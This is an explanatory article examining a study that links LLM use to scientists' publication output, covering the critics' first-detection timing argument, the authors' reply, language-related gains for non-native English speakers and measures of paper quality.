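The team estimated a rise of 25.1% in fields where papers most often have a single author. This figure may be a better guide to what one writer gains, because there is less doubt about who used the LLM. But scientists who work alone may differ from those in large groups, for instance in how much time they spend writing.

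These checks rule out several ordinary explanations. But almost all of them date AI adoption from the first flagged paper, so an error in that rule would affect all of those checks. Positive results in 86 fields are therefore much weaker evidence than 86 independent confirmations would be.

The team's August 2026 reply to Renault and colleagues gives smaller estimates from different designs. In one, Kusumegi and colleagues compared the monthly output of authors with a flagged paper in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. It rose by 17.3%, or by 25.1% for authors with a paper above the 0.5 threshold. This time the stricter threshold gives the larger rise, which fits the team's explanation of the table above, because this design has no comparison group that could include undetected AI users. But without a comparison group, the measured rise also includes any general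 change in posting habits over those two years.

In another design, the team matched each new adopter with authors who had posted the same number of papers in the adoption month but had no flagged paper so far. The result was 0.068 on the logarithmic scale, a rise of about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 9%. The team regards this as a lower bound because some of the comparison group later used LLMs themselves and were flagged by the detector. Even so, the gap between 7% and the published 36.2% is much larger than the margin of error on either figure.

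### The team's own cautions

In the original article, the researchers named two reasons not to attribute the rise to LLMs. One is self-selection. Scientists choose whether to use ChatGPT, and those who do may be about to have a productive year anyway. A postdoc who needs publications for the job market has good reason both to post more papers and to try a tool that speeds up writing. So does the head of a lab that has just won a large grant and taken on three new students. The regression's author effects don't correct for this, because they remove only differences between authors that stay constant, and these circumstances change.

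The adoption date also depends on output. In the version they posted themselves, Kusumegi and colleagues warn that the "adoption time" may be "endogenous to productivity", meaning that how much people post affects when they seem to adopt. The team can detect someone's LLM use only when that person posts a paper. A biologist who starts using ChatGPT in March but posts nothing until September is counted as adopting in September, and any time saved over the summer counts as "before". That delay would tend to hide part of a real gain. But busy months also give the detector more papers to flag, so they are more likely to become adoption months, and the months just before a first flag are more likely to be quiet.

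## Could the method itself have produced the rise?

The main criticism of the study concerns the quiet months before an author's first flagged paper. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, economists at three French institutions, posted their comment in May 2026, and *PNAS* published a revised version on 11 August. They object to first-detection timing, the rule that dates each author's adoption of LLMs to the month of their first flagged paper. They show that this rule can make output seem to rise even among people whose output never changes.

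This objection is separate from the team's own warning about self-selection. Self-selection, such as a postdoc taking up ChatGPT just as a productive year begins, would distort almost any comparison of users with non-users. First-detection timing would create a false rise even if who used ChatGPT, and when, were random. Calling the result an association instead of an effect doesn't answer the objection, because the same pattern can appear when AI use and output are unrelated.

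### Busy months attract flags

Suppose the detector flags any given paper with probability *p*. An author who posts *n* papers in a month escapes without a flag with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each paper has a 30% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in a month is zero with no papers, 30% with one, 51% with two and 83% with five. A person's first flag therefore tends to fall in a month when they post many papers. For this reason, the Cornell team left the month of the first flag, the adoption month, out of their average.

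But the rule also affects the months before adoption. A month after ChatGPT's release counts as "before" only if it had no flagged paper. Busy months are more likely to have one, so the months that qualify are quieter than usual for that author. Months after the first flag count whether or not the detector flags anything in them, so they are ordinary months. Comparing the two periods therefore shows a rise even if the author hasn't changed.

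Renault and colleagues worked out the size of this false rise for the simplest case, in which papers arrive at random at a steady average rate μ (a Poisson process). The flagged papers then arrive at rate *p*μ and the unflagged ones at rate (1 − *p*)μ, independently of each other. A month without flags contains only unflagged papers, so it averages (1 − *p*)μ, while an ordinary month averages μ. The ratio of the two is 1/(1 − *p*). The regression works in logarithms, so every coefficient after the adoption month equals

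−log(1 − *p*)

An author who posts 0.2 papers a month is close to the arXiv average. If *p* is 0.3, this author averages 0.14 papers in the month before the first flag and 0.2 in later months. That is an apparent rise of 43%, or a coefficient of 0.36, even though nobody in the example has used an LLM. In the adoption month, the author averages about 1.17 papers, more than eight times the average for the month before.

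The author's rate of posting drops out of the formula, so the false rise depends only on *p*, the share of papers that the detector flags. At a flag rate of 5% the false rise is about 5%, and at 50% output appears to double. A more accurate detector would not remove the false rise. With a perfect detector, *p* would be the true share of papers written with AI, and the month before an author's first such paper would still contain no AI-assisted papers. For the same reason, Renault and colleagues give little weight to the team's rerun with GPTZero, which changed the detector but kept the rule.

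### Why the comparison group doesn't cancel it

Subtracting the change among non-adopters should remove anything that affects both groups. It fails here because the same flags determine who counts as a non-adopter, namely any author with no flagged paper up to June 2024. In their reply, Kusumegi and colleagues accept that this lowers the non-adopters' measured output by the same factor, 1 − *p*.

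An example with two authors who behave identically shows the consequences. Both post 0.2 papers a month throughout, neither uses an LLM, and the detector flags 30% of papers at random. As in the study, flags count only from January 2023. The figures below are inferred from the simple model and are not results from either team.

| Period | Average papers a month, author first flagged in July 2023 | Average papers a month, author never flagged |
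|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| January to June 2023 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| July 2023 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| August 2023 to June 2024 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

After July, the "adopter" is back at the 2022 level of 0.20. The "non-adopter" appears to have lost 30% of output since 2022, falling to 0.14, because anyone who posted more in 2023 and 2024 was more likely to get a flag and leave the group. The first figure is 43% higher than the second, the same false rise as before. So using 2022 as the reference instead of the month before adoption would still produce the false rise, as long as the never-flagged authors are the comparison group.

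Real scientists tend to post papers in bursts rather than at the steady random rate the formula assumes. A lab may post nothing for six months and then three papers in a fortnight. These bursts make the months without a flag even quieter, relative to the average, than the formula predicts. A busy spell that outlasts the adoption month also raises output in the months after it. For both reasons, the formula probably understates the problem in real data, and measuring its size there requires tests on actual papers.

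### The simulation and the missing month

Before turning to real papers, Renault and colleagues tested the mechanism by simulating 10,000 authors whose output varied at random from month to month and had no connection to AI. They used a flag probability of 0.3 and ran the simulation 100 times. When they drew the adoption dates at random, the estimated effects stayed near zero. When they used the first detection as the adoption date, the estimates spiked sharply in the adoption month and stayed positive afterward.

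The May version of the comment also reports how often the method would find a statistically significant effect where none existed. With first-detection timing, it did so in 99.8% of cases. With random timing, it did so in 4.9%, about what a test with a 5% error rate should give.

They then ran the Cornell team's code and included the adoption month, which the published graph omits. Output jumps in that month, which confirms that first flags land in busy months in the real data too. We can't tell from the spike how much of the later rise is false, since a real gain from AI could also follow it.

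### Placebo tests on real papers

In statistics, a placebo test reruns an analysis with a fake cause, which should show no effect if the method is sound. Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv part of the study from public records and tried four fake causes, keeping first-detection timing each time.

For the random test, the researchers randomly flagged papers that appeared after ChatGPT's release. For the word test, they flagged abstracts containing a neutral word such as "theory", "data" or "from", which people and LLMs use about equally often. They also reran the whole analysis for the period from January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The table shows the average coefficient after adoption and the percentage rise it implies.

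| What set the adoption date | Average coefficient | Implied rise |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM detector, 2022 to 2024 | 0.36 | 43% |
| A neutral word | 0.37 | 45% |
| A random flag | 0.30 | 35% |
| The LLM detector, before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

The *PNAS* version adds a fourth test, in which authors became "adopters" with their first paper that scored *below* the 0.1 threshold, and so looked human-written. Output rose after that date too, and by more than under the original definition. Under the formula, this rule's much higher flag rate can explain the larger rise, since well over half of all papers score below the threshold. Taken at face value, the result would instead mean that writing without AI makes scientists more productive.

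These tests show that a rise after the first flag is not, by itself, evidence that AI helped, but they don't settle whether the whole rise in the Cornell study is false. The near-match between 0.36 and 0.37 is less damaging than it looks, because the size of a fake result depends on how often the fake flag appears, and a common enough word could match almost any published figure. By the formula, a coefficient of 0.36 requires a flag rate of about 30%, but the Cornell detector flagged 14.7% of papers.

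The pre-ChatGPT result is also hard to interpret. It is the only one of the four that uses the real detector in its normal direction in a period when nobody could have been using ChatGPT, and its false rise of 0.11 is less than a third of the main one. The remaining 0.25 can't simply be treated as the real effect, because the detector flagged fewer papers in those years and the formula therefore predicts a smaller false rise. Under the formula, a coefficient of 0.11 corresponds to a flag rate of about 10%.

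### How much of the rise is left?

The Cornell team answered the comment on 3 August 2026, eight days before the *PNAS* version appeared, but the *PNAS* version doesn't cite the reply. The team's main point concerned flag rates. They flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector, ran the same event study on both sets of flags, and measured how far the detector's line lay above the random one.

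| Detection threshold | Papers flagged | False rise predicted by the formula | Published arXiv estimate | Excess over random flags, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.7% | 0.159 | 0.362 | 0.119 (0.068 to 0.169) |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 0.056 | 0.201 | 0.183 (0.121 to 0.244) |

An excess of 0.119 is a rise of about 13%, and 0.183 is about 20%. Neither interval includes zero, so random flags at the right rate don't reproduce all of the rise found with the detector. This is good evidence that the detector's flags are related to output beyond the effect of the timing rule.

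It gives weaker support to the team's further claim that the distortion is "small relative to the measured association". The critics' reconstruction of the detector's line averaged 0.36. If the team's line is about as high, the line for random flags must reach roughly 0.24, and two-thirds of the apparent rise at the main threshold comes from the method. The claim fits much better at the 0.5 threshold, where the formula predicts a false rise of only 0.056.

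The team argues that the random flags overstate the distortion. If ChatGPT raised an author's output from one paper a year to six, a random flag would probably fall on one of the six, so the fake adoption date would be close to the real one and the placebo would pick up a real gain. In their data, actual adopters are 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the placebo "adopters" as chance would predict. The excess remains when they group authors by how much they posted in 2020 and 2021.

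The argument is sound in principle, but that overlap doesn't show that the placebo contains a real gain. Any author who posted a lot in 2023, for whatever reason, had more chances to get both kinds of flag. Grouping people by what they posted two years earlier doesn't hold their 2023 output fixed. A real AI effect also can't explain the false rise in the simulation or in the data from before ChatGPT.

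Kusumegi and colleagues also noticed that most of the months before adoption lie below the reference month with random flags, but not with the real detector. They therefore repeated the comparison with all the earlier months as the baseline, and set the random flag rate so that the spikes in the adoption month matched. The real detector still showed a larger rise, by 0.10 at the 0.1 threshold and 0.13 at the 0.5 threshold.

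### Designs that avoid the quiet months

The reply also contains four analyses meant to avoid the problem entirely. Two of them, which avoid it for different reasons, gave the lower estimates of 17.3% and about 7%.

To calculate the 17.3%, the team dated adoption in 2023 and compared output in early 2022 with output in early 2024. No month in either window had to be free of flags, so the method didn't make output artificially low in either. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT gave −0.9%, and 0.0% with the stricter threshold. That result also answers the concern that busy spells could raise output more in the 2024 window than in the 2022 one because the 2024 window is closer to the year of the flag. But it doesn't make up for the lack of a comparison group, because posting in general may have grown more from 2022 to 2024 than in the earlier years.

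The 7% estimate uses a better comparison group than the original. The authors whom the team matched with new adopters needed only to have no flags so far and could get one later. Like the adopters, they therefore have low output in the earlier months and normal output in the later ones, so the false jump appears in both groups and cancels out. The team's separate estimates for each month from January 2023 to March 2024 mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.13 on the logarithmic scale. On data from before ChatGPT, none of the monthly estimates differs significantly from zero.

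The 7% estimate is the most convincing result in the exchange because it keeps a comparison group and removes the fault the critics identified. The team calls it a lower bound, but that applies only to the association between ChatGPT use and output. If people tend to take up ChatGPT when they are about to have a productive year, ChatGPT's own effect could be smaller than 7%.

The third analysis doesn't use an adoption date. The team tested whether authors post more papers in a quarter when their papers from the previous quarter showed more signs of AI. An author's output rose by 0.031 when the share of flagged papers in the previous quarter went from none to all, and by 0.071 when papers had to pass the 0.5 threshold to count as flagged. If output here is a plain count of papers, as the team's equation suggests, 0.031 a quarter is about one extra paper every eight years. The same test on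 data from before ChatGPT gave negative estimates, which are imprecise but still rule out a built-in upward bias as large as the real results. The analysis is therefore fairly secure evidence of an increase, though a tiny one.

For the last analysis, the team ranked papers by AI share and flagged the same number from the top, from the bottom or at random. If only the flag rate mattered, all three methods should give the same estimate. When the team flagged just 0.2% of papers (one in 500), the estimate was higher for the top of the ranking than for the random selection, and lower for the bottom, with a gap of 15.3% between top and bottom. So AI share carries some information about output, but the three estimates converge as the team flags more papers. The team suggests this is because the methods begin to pick out the same cases. At flag rates up to 50%, the top and bottom groups have no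 papers in common, so any overlap between them has to come from authors with papers in both.

### Why do stricter thresholds give smaller estimates?

The estimates were smaller at stricter thresholds. In the original supplement, the Cornell team attributed this to light users of LLMs ending up in the comparison group. Renault and colleagues argue instead that a stricter threshold flags fewer papers, which makes the false rise smaller.

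The flag rates in the reply show roughly how much of the decline the critics' explanation can account for. When the share of flagged papers drops from 14.7% to 5.4%, the formula predicts that the false rise shrinks by 0.103. The published estimate shrank by 0.161, so the flag rate accounts for nearly two-thirds of the decline, or about four-fifths if the published numbers are percentages and not logarithms. Misclassified users could explain the rest, so both sides may be partly right.

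The team also supported their reading by keeping only the clear cases, which brought the arXiv estimate back up to 0.375. Under this rule, adopters still can't have an earlier paper above 0.1, and non-adopters can't have one at any time. The condition that lowers the number of papers in the earlier months is therefore the same as in the main analysis. The false rise should also return to about its old size, so the arXiv result fits both explanations.

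On the other two servers, though, the estimates for clear cases were well above the original ones, rising from 0.529 to 0.637 on bioRxiv and from 0.598 to 0.719 on SSRN. An unchanged timing problem wouldn't produce that increase. It would appear if heavier AI use went with larger gains, but dropping prolific authors with middling scores from the comparison group could also produce it.

The excess over random flags is a cleaner test because it accounts for the flag rate. This excess is larger at the strict threshold (0.183) than at the loose one (0.119), whereas the critics' mechanism alone would make it smaller. But the two intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

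### What the criticism leaves open

Renault and colleagues conclude only that this design can't separate a real gain from a false one, not that LLMs leave scientists' output unchanged. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of research on AI in scholarly publishing, also concludes that the design does not identify a benefit, but that the criticism doesn't rule one out.

The critics tested only arXiv data. The rule was the same on bioRxiv and SSRN, so the problem must exist there too, but its size depends on how many papers the detector flagged on each server. This matters because the largest published increases came from those two servers.

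The criticism applies to every result that tracks authors' output from their first flagged paper, including the comparison between native and non-native English speakers. The shift in adopters' reference lists also relies on first-flag dates, but it measures which works people cite, so the formula for paper counts doesn't apply directly. The findings on writing complexity compare papers with one another and use no adoption dates. The Bing analysis uses the date Microsoft launched its chatbot. Renault and colleagues say they have not systematically investigated the study's other analyses.

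Even a perfect fix to the timing rule would leave the older problem that researchers choose whether and when to adopt AI. Kusumegi and colleagues state that none of the new estimates is causal.

### Dating adoption independently of output

As a remedy, Renault and colleagues propose dating people's first use of AI from something other than their papers. Usage logs are the most direct source. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. OpenAI, which employs two of the three and pays the other as a contractor, holds the records. Such a log shows that someone used the tool in March even if they post no paper until September.

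Researchers would still have to link such logs to publication records, and the date a scientist joined a plan isn't necessarily the date of first use. The scientist may have used a free account for a year beforehand, or may use a rival product that the log doesn't cover. Logs fix the timing problem, but they don't remove self-selection, because scientists still choose whether to use AI.

Surveys can cover several products. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom said they used AI every day. A survey could also ask when people started, though few will remember the month. It would work better to ask the same scientists every few months whether they use AI, and to record their answers before anyone counts their papers.

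Dealing with self-selection as well requires someone other than the scientist to decide who gets access. For example, a university could give a paid AI tool to half its departments in January, chosen by lottery, and to the rest a year later. Researchers would count the papers of everyone in both halves, including people who never open the tool. Scientists in the same department would then have the same starting date however much they publish, and they couldn't change it by posting more papers.

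This design makes the effect of AI harder to detect. Suppose 60% of scientists use AI in the departments with early access, and 30% use free versions in the others. If AI raises a user's output by 20%, average output rises by 12% in the first group and 6% in the second, a difference of only about 6%. Detecting that would take many scientists and probably several years, given how long papers take. Companies including Microsoft and Accenture have run trials of this type with programmers, whose output is much quicker to measure.

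Governments sometimes create a similar comparison by accident. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month in spring 2023, at a time unrelated to scientists' publishing schedules. But a month is short compared with the time it takes to write a paper, and determined users could get around the block. Longer differences in access between institutions or countries would be more useful, provided that the places with and without access were otherwise following similar trends.

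## Did scientists who are not native English speakers gain most?

They did in the published estimates. Authors with Asian names had larger rises in output than authors with Caucasian names on all three servers, and the gap was widest on bioRxiv. Kusumegi and colleagues had sensibly predicted this, because most influential research appears in English and a tool that speeds up writing should most help people who write English slowly. But the team had to guess who was a native speaker, and they measured each group's gain from the first flagged paper, so the timing problem affects these estimates too.

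### What writing in a second language costs

*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities who had each published at least one paper in English as first author. Among those with only one such paper, people from countries with moderate English skills, such as Spain, took about 51% longer than native speakers to write a first draft, and people from countries with low English skills, such as Japan, took about 30% longer. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between these two groups may be due to chance. Non-native speakers also estimated they would write the same paper faster in their own language than native speakers write in English, which suggests that the delay comes from having to use English.

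The disadvantages continue after the first draft. Among the same newcomers, 36% to 38% of non-native speakers said a journal had rejected one of their papers over its English, compared with 14% of native speakers. Spanish, Bolivian and Ukrainian authors tended to ask someone to check their English as a favour, while Japanese authors tended to pay for editing. Authors from Bangladesh and Nepal did neither for most of their papers, so free chatbots may have given many of them their first access to language editing. An earlier survey of Colombian biologists, *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* (Ramírez-Castañeda, 2020), found that 43.5% had faced rejections or revisions over grammar or style, but it included no native speakers for comparison. Both surveys rely on self-reports, mostly about papers from before LLMs were in common use.

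Amano and colleagues found no gap in writing time among researchers later in their careers. Their survey found the clearest disadvantage among beginners, whom the Cornell study leaves out because it followed only established authors. Newcomers from countries with low English skills also needed about 91% more time than native speakers to read a paper, and a reading disadvantage remained even among experienced researchers. An LLM could help with reading too, by summarizing or translating papers.

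### Guessing who is a native speaker

Preprint servers don't record anyone's first language, so the Cornell team inferred it from names and institutions. They used two programs that predict a person's race or ethnicity from the spelling of their name. One, trained on US census data and Florida voter records, sorts names into five racial groups. The other assigns one of 12 ethnic labels, such as Chinese, Japanese and English. Each is right about 85% of the time in tests.

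To classify authors by institution, the team looked at the affiliations on all their papers. Authors counted as working in Asia if at least 80% of their affiliations were in China, Korea or Japan, and as working in an English-speaking country if at least 80% were in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. Many arXiv papers don't list affiliations, so for those the team assigned the submitter's country to all the co-authors.

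Even a perfect name classifier would often misidentify an author's native language. A chemist called Chen who grew up in Ohio has an Asian name but is a native English speaker, and a Polish physicist at Oxford is grouped with Caucasian authors at English-speaking institutions. The second program identifies East Asian names well but has trouble telling English names from French or German ones. On arXiv, the first program classified 55% of authors as white, while the second labelled only 15% as English.

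Kusumegi and colleagues argue that these errors make their result conservative, because non-native speakers misplaced in the Caucasian group should raise its estimated gain and narrow the gap with the Asian group. The argument holds if language causes the gap. But scientists in China and the United States also differ in other ways, such as how strongly their employers reward publication counts, and more accurate labels wouldn't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of language.

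### The estimates by name and country

| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian names, anywhere | 43.0% | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, anywhere | 25.7% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

These figures come from the legend of the study's chart. For Asian-named authors at Asian institutions on arXiv, the article's text gives 43.0% instead of 37.7%. The legend gives 43.0% for all authors with East Asian names, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

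If language drives the gains, Asian-named authors working in Asia should gain more than those working in the United States or Britain, who use English every day and are more likely to have grown up with it. They did on bioRxiv, and the difference was statistically significant. On SSRN the difference was in the same direction but could be chance. On arXiv, authors in Asia gained less than East Asian-named authors as a whole, which doesn't fit the language explanation and is obscured by the slip. The arXiv country labels are the least reliable of the three, which may be part of the reason.

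The results for Caucasian names don't fit a simple language effect very well either. The group with Caucasian names working anywhere presumably includes many scientists in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, yet its gain is at most two percentage points above that of Caucasian-named authors in English-speaking countries. The team doesn't report how many of the group work in continental Europe. If half do, the gain on arXiv for those scientists would be roughly 28%, compared with 24% for those in English-speaking countries. De Vaan told AIChE that it was unsurprising to find the largest gains in Asian countries, because most non-native English speakers are there, but Europe's many non-native speakers don't seem to have gained nearly as much.

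The team also estimated gains for each of 43 countries with at least 100 arXiv authors. Gains tended to be higher in countries where English is not the native language. This supports the idea that non-native speakers gained more, although only a few of the 43 countries can be native English-speaking.

Faster writing could plausibly explain the gap on arXiv, but the gap on bioRxiv looks too large for it to be the only cause. Suppose a native speaker spends 100 days on a paper, 20 of them writing, and a non-native speaker spends 110 because the writing takes 30. If an LLM brings both down to the same writing time, the non-native speaker's output grows by 1.10 times as large a factor as the native speaker's. The ratio on arXiv is close to that, at 1.11 (1.377 divided by 1.237), but on bioRxiv it is 1.35. If non-native speakers take 50% longer to write, writing would have to take up 70% of a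 native speaker's time on a paper to produce that ratio, which is hard to believe of biologists. Time saved on reading, coding or revisions could make up some of the difference.

### More flags, larger gains

The timing problem could also explain the gap. Under the critics' formula, the false rise depends on how often the detector flags a group's papers, so a group that uses LLMs more will appear to gain more from them even if nobody's output has changed. This is an inference from the formula and not a published result, because Renault and colleagues did not split authors by language.

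Suppose the true effect is zero in two groups, but the detector flags 20% of one group's papers and 35% of the other's. The formula, −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share flagged, gives coefficients of 0.22 and 0.43, or apparent rises of 25% and 54%. The second group therefore seems to benefit about twice as much. With real papers, the coefficient is even more sensitive to the flag rate. When Renault and colleagues randomly flagged 10%, 20% and 30% of arXiv papers, the false coefficients were 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44.

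The table uses the same formula to show what flag rate among papers by Asian-named authors in Asia would produce the whole of each published gap with no real difference in benefit. The calculation assumes a flag rate of 10% for papers by Caucasian-named authors in English-speaking countries. The results are ranges because it is unclear whether the published figures are true percentages or logarithms.

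| Server | Flag rate needed among Asian-named authors in Asia |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 19% to 22% |
| SSRN | 30% to 41% |
| bioRxiv | 33% to 45% |

On arXiv, a flag rate about twice as high would be enough, which is quite plausible. On the other two servers, it would have to be three to four times as high, which is less plausible. But scientists post papers in bursts, which makes the false rise larger than the formula predicts, so smaller differences might be enough. Detector bias probably works in the opposite direction, since Wu and Yao found that this type of detector overstates AI use in English-speaking countries.

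Even if every paper were flagged correctly, a real difference in how often the groups used LLMs would produce the same false gap. The Cornell team could test for this by flagging each group's papers at random, at that group's own rate, and checking whether a gap appears.

### Who took up AI writing?

Non-native speakers seem to use LLMs more. In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) studied about two million biomedical papers accepted between 2021 and 2024. They used the same kind of word-frequency method as the Cornell team, but on introductions and discussions, because they considered abstracts too short to give a stable estimate for a single paper.

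In non-English-speaking countries, the estimated share of AI-written sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% over the period. In English-speaking countries, it rose from 5.7% to 17.1%. The starting figures must be false alarms, because ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021. The false alarm rate was higher in English-speaking countries, as Wu and Yao's results would suggest. After controlling for factors such as journal and subfield, Liu and colleagues found that the average increase was 2 percentage points larger in non-English-speaking countries.

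Countries varied widely around that average. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the average share rose by 10.2 percentage points in China but only 3.5 points in the Netherlands, which has the best English skills in the ranking the researchers used. Across countries, the increase tended to be larger where English proficiency was lower (a correlation of −0.65). Lin and Zhu (2025) also found higher rates of LLM-assisted writing among non-native speakers, according to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026).

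AI writing also grew faster among corresponding authors with shorter careers, fewer publications and fewer citations, and at lower-ranked institutions. Among first authors in non-English-speaking countries, though, seniority made no significant difference. First authors usually write the draft, so Liu and colleagues suggest that language matters more for them than status. Scientists who had published AI research before 2023 increased their use of AI writing by about one percentage point more than others.

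Liu and colleagues found a much weaker link between AI writing and output than the Cornell study did. They compared how many papers each author published in 2021–2022 and in 2023–2024. A 10-point larger increase in AI share was associated with about 0.25 more papers for first authors and 0.33 more for corresponding authors over the two years. The association was stronger in non-English-speaking countries, but by only about 0.04 papers for the same 10 points, or one extra paper for every 25 authors.

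Even that may be too high. Many authors had only a few papers, so Liu and colleagues scored each author by the paper with the highest AI share in each period. Someone who publishes six papers instead of three has more chances to get a high score. Higher output can therefore raise measured AI use, much as it makes an author's first flag come earlier in the Cornell study.

### Does more fluent English get papers published?

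*Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science* (2025), by researchers at the University of Basel and Georgetown University, measured how closely the language of 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 matched a benchmark of American scientific writing. Papers from non-English-speaking countries were 0.15% closer to the benchmark in 2023 than in 2022, and 0.4% closer in 2024, according to Science|Business' *A study suggests AI is helping non-native English speakers write better papers*. The shift was strongest in countries whose languages differ most from English, and there was none before 2022. The trend is statistically clear, but it's unclear whether a referee would notice a change of 0.4%.

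The rest of that headline, that these authors "gain a publishing edge", is something the researchers expect but did not measure. Christian Rutzer, one of the researchers, reasons that some authors in English-speaking countries used to get into journals through better prose rather than better content. He expects that once everyone's prose is good, weaker researchers in those countries will lose out and stronger ones will improve their papers.

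*Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) found a similar convergence in over a million arXiv abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, native and non-native speakers, again identified by their names, became more alike in the variety of words they used. Non-native speakers' language also became more complex. That may not help them, since the Cornell team found that among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published.

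Referees respond to the quality of the English. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) describes a study in which abstracts in native-like English got higher ratings for scientific quality than otherwise identical ones in non-native-like English. An LLM can fix the English, but referees can also use the prose to guess where an author comes from, and LLMs give them new clues.

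Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, looked for this at ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose referee reports the Cornell team also used. They analysed 76,453 reviews of 20,827 submissions from 2018 to 2024, using language models to pick out sentences that praised or criticized the clarity of the writing. They then compared papers by the share of authors from countries whose applicants must normally take an English test to study at Stanford. Papers with a larger share of these authors got lower scores, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it. This held even after they accounted for what the same referee wrote about accuracy, novelty and other merits. ICLR hides authors' names from referees, so the writing is one of the few clues to where a paper comes from.

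The gaps narrowed a little after ChatGPT's release, but most of the changes were not statistically significant. The exception was authors in China, whom referees no longer rated more harshly than everyone else. The "after" estimates are based on little data, because the 2024 conference was the only one in the sample whose authors could have used ChatGPT to write their submissions. Lepp and Smith don't treat the changes as effects of ChatGPT, and finding no significant improvement at a single conference isn't strong evidence that there was none.

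Their interviews with 14 people involved in the conference suggest why fixing the grammar may not be enough. Several said that as referees they used to take missing plurals and clumsy long sentences as signs of a non-native author. Now they look for "delve" and flowery phrasing, because they assume that non-native speakers rely on ChatGPT more. One referee admitted to distrusting both papers with grammatical errors and papers that sound like AI, and described the authors' position as "damned if you do". Lepp told Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025) that a referee biased against people from China will express that bias in other ways once the language improves. Interviews with 14 volunteers can't establish how common this is, but the assumption that non-native speakers rely on ChatGPT more is broadly accurate, which may make it hard to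 change.

### Will scientific output shift between countries?

Kusumegi and colleagues wrote that the gains were probably large enough to imply "a shift in the market share of scientific production" towards non-English-speaking countries. They didn't say how large the shift would be, but their estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose scientists in China, Korea and Japan post half the papers in a field, and scientists in English-speaking countries post the other half. If everyone adopted LLMs and got the published arXiv gain for their group, the Asian share would rise from 50% to 52.7%. With the bioRxiv gains, it would reach 57.5%. If both groups gained the same amount, the share would stay at 50%, so the prediction depends on the difference between the groups' gains, which the timing problem puts in doubt.

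Some of the shift was also under way before ChatGPT. Lepp and Smith found that authors from countries subject to the English test overtook authors from exempt countries at ICLR between 2022 and 2023, too early for ChatGPT to have had much effect. Funding and the number of scientists also affect a country's share. The Cornell estimates leave out newcomers.

The newest country figures measure LLM use. Holzwarth and colleagues found a wide gap in use between Chinese and British biomedical papers, which makes a shift in output possible but doesn't show that Chinese scientists are publishing more because of LLMs. To show that, researchers would need to find that non-English-speaking countries' share of papers has grown faster since 2022 than its earlier trend predicts. They would also have to count accepted papers separately from preprints, because preprints don't have to get past referees who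 look for signs of LLM writing, such as the word "delve".

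## Were the AI-assisted papers of lower quality?

By the study's measures, LLM-assisted papers did somewhat worse than other papers. The gap was small for abstracts of middling complexity, and on bioRxiv and SSRN it nearly disappeared among papers from the same field and month. Kusumegi and colleagues put more weight on their finding that papers with more complex writing did better when no AI help was detected, but worse when they were LLM-assisted. The team concluded that "complex LLM-generated language often disguises weak scientific contributions", which is a stronger claim than their numbers support.

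### Two stand-ins for quality

The first proxy for quality is whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a journal or at a conference by mid-2024. The sample is 177,880 preprints from arXiv, 58,958 from bioRxiv and 31,959 from SSRN. This measure doesn't distinguish a paper in *Nature* from one in a journal that accepts nearly everything, or a paper still under review from one that every journal has rejected.

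The second is the score that referees gave each submission to ICLR 2024. They could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 means just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. ICLR is a useful second test because it covers the field that the team had mostly removed from its arXiv data.

Referee scores are noisy. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that when two committees at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, scored the same papers in 2021, their average scores had a correlation of only about 0.58. Roughly two-fifths of the variation in a committee's scores was therefore specific to that committee.

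This kind of noise doesn't favour either group of papers, but referees' use of LLMs might favour one. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites an estimate that referees wrote at least 15.8% of the ICLR 2024 reviews with AI assistance. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found that LLM-assisted reviews scored weak ICLR papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviews did, with almost no difference for better papers. (The three are at Cornell but were not part of the *Science* study's team.) If LLM-assisted papers are more often weak, these higher scores will have made the gap in quality look smaller than it is.

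### Measuring complex prose

The team's measure of writing complexity is the Flesch Reading Ease score, an old formula for how easy a text is to read, with its sign reversed:

writing complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

Higher scores mean harder prose, and most scores are negative. An abstract with 25-word sentences and an average of 1.9 syllables a word scores 25.4 + 160.7 − 206.8, or about −21. An abstract with sentences of the same length but an average of 2.1 syllables a word scores about −4.

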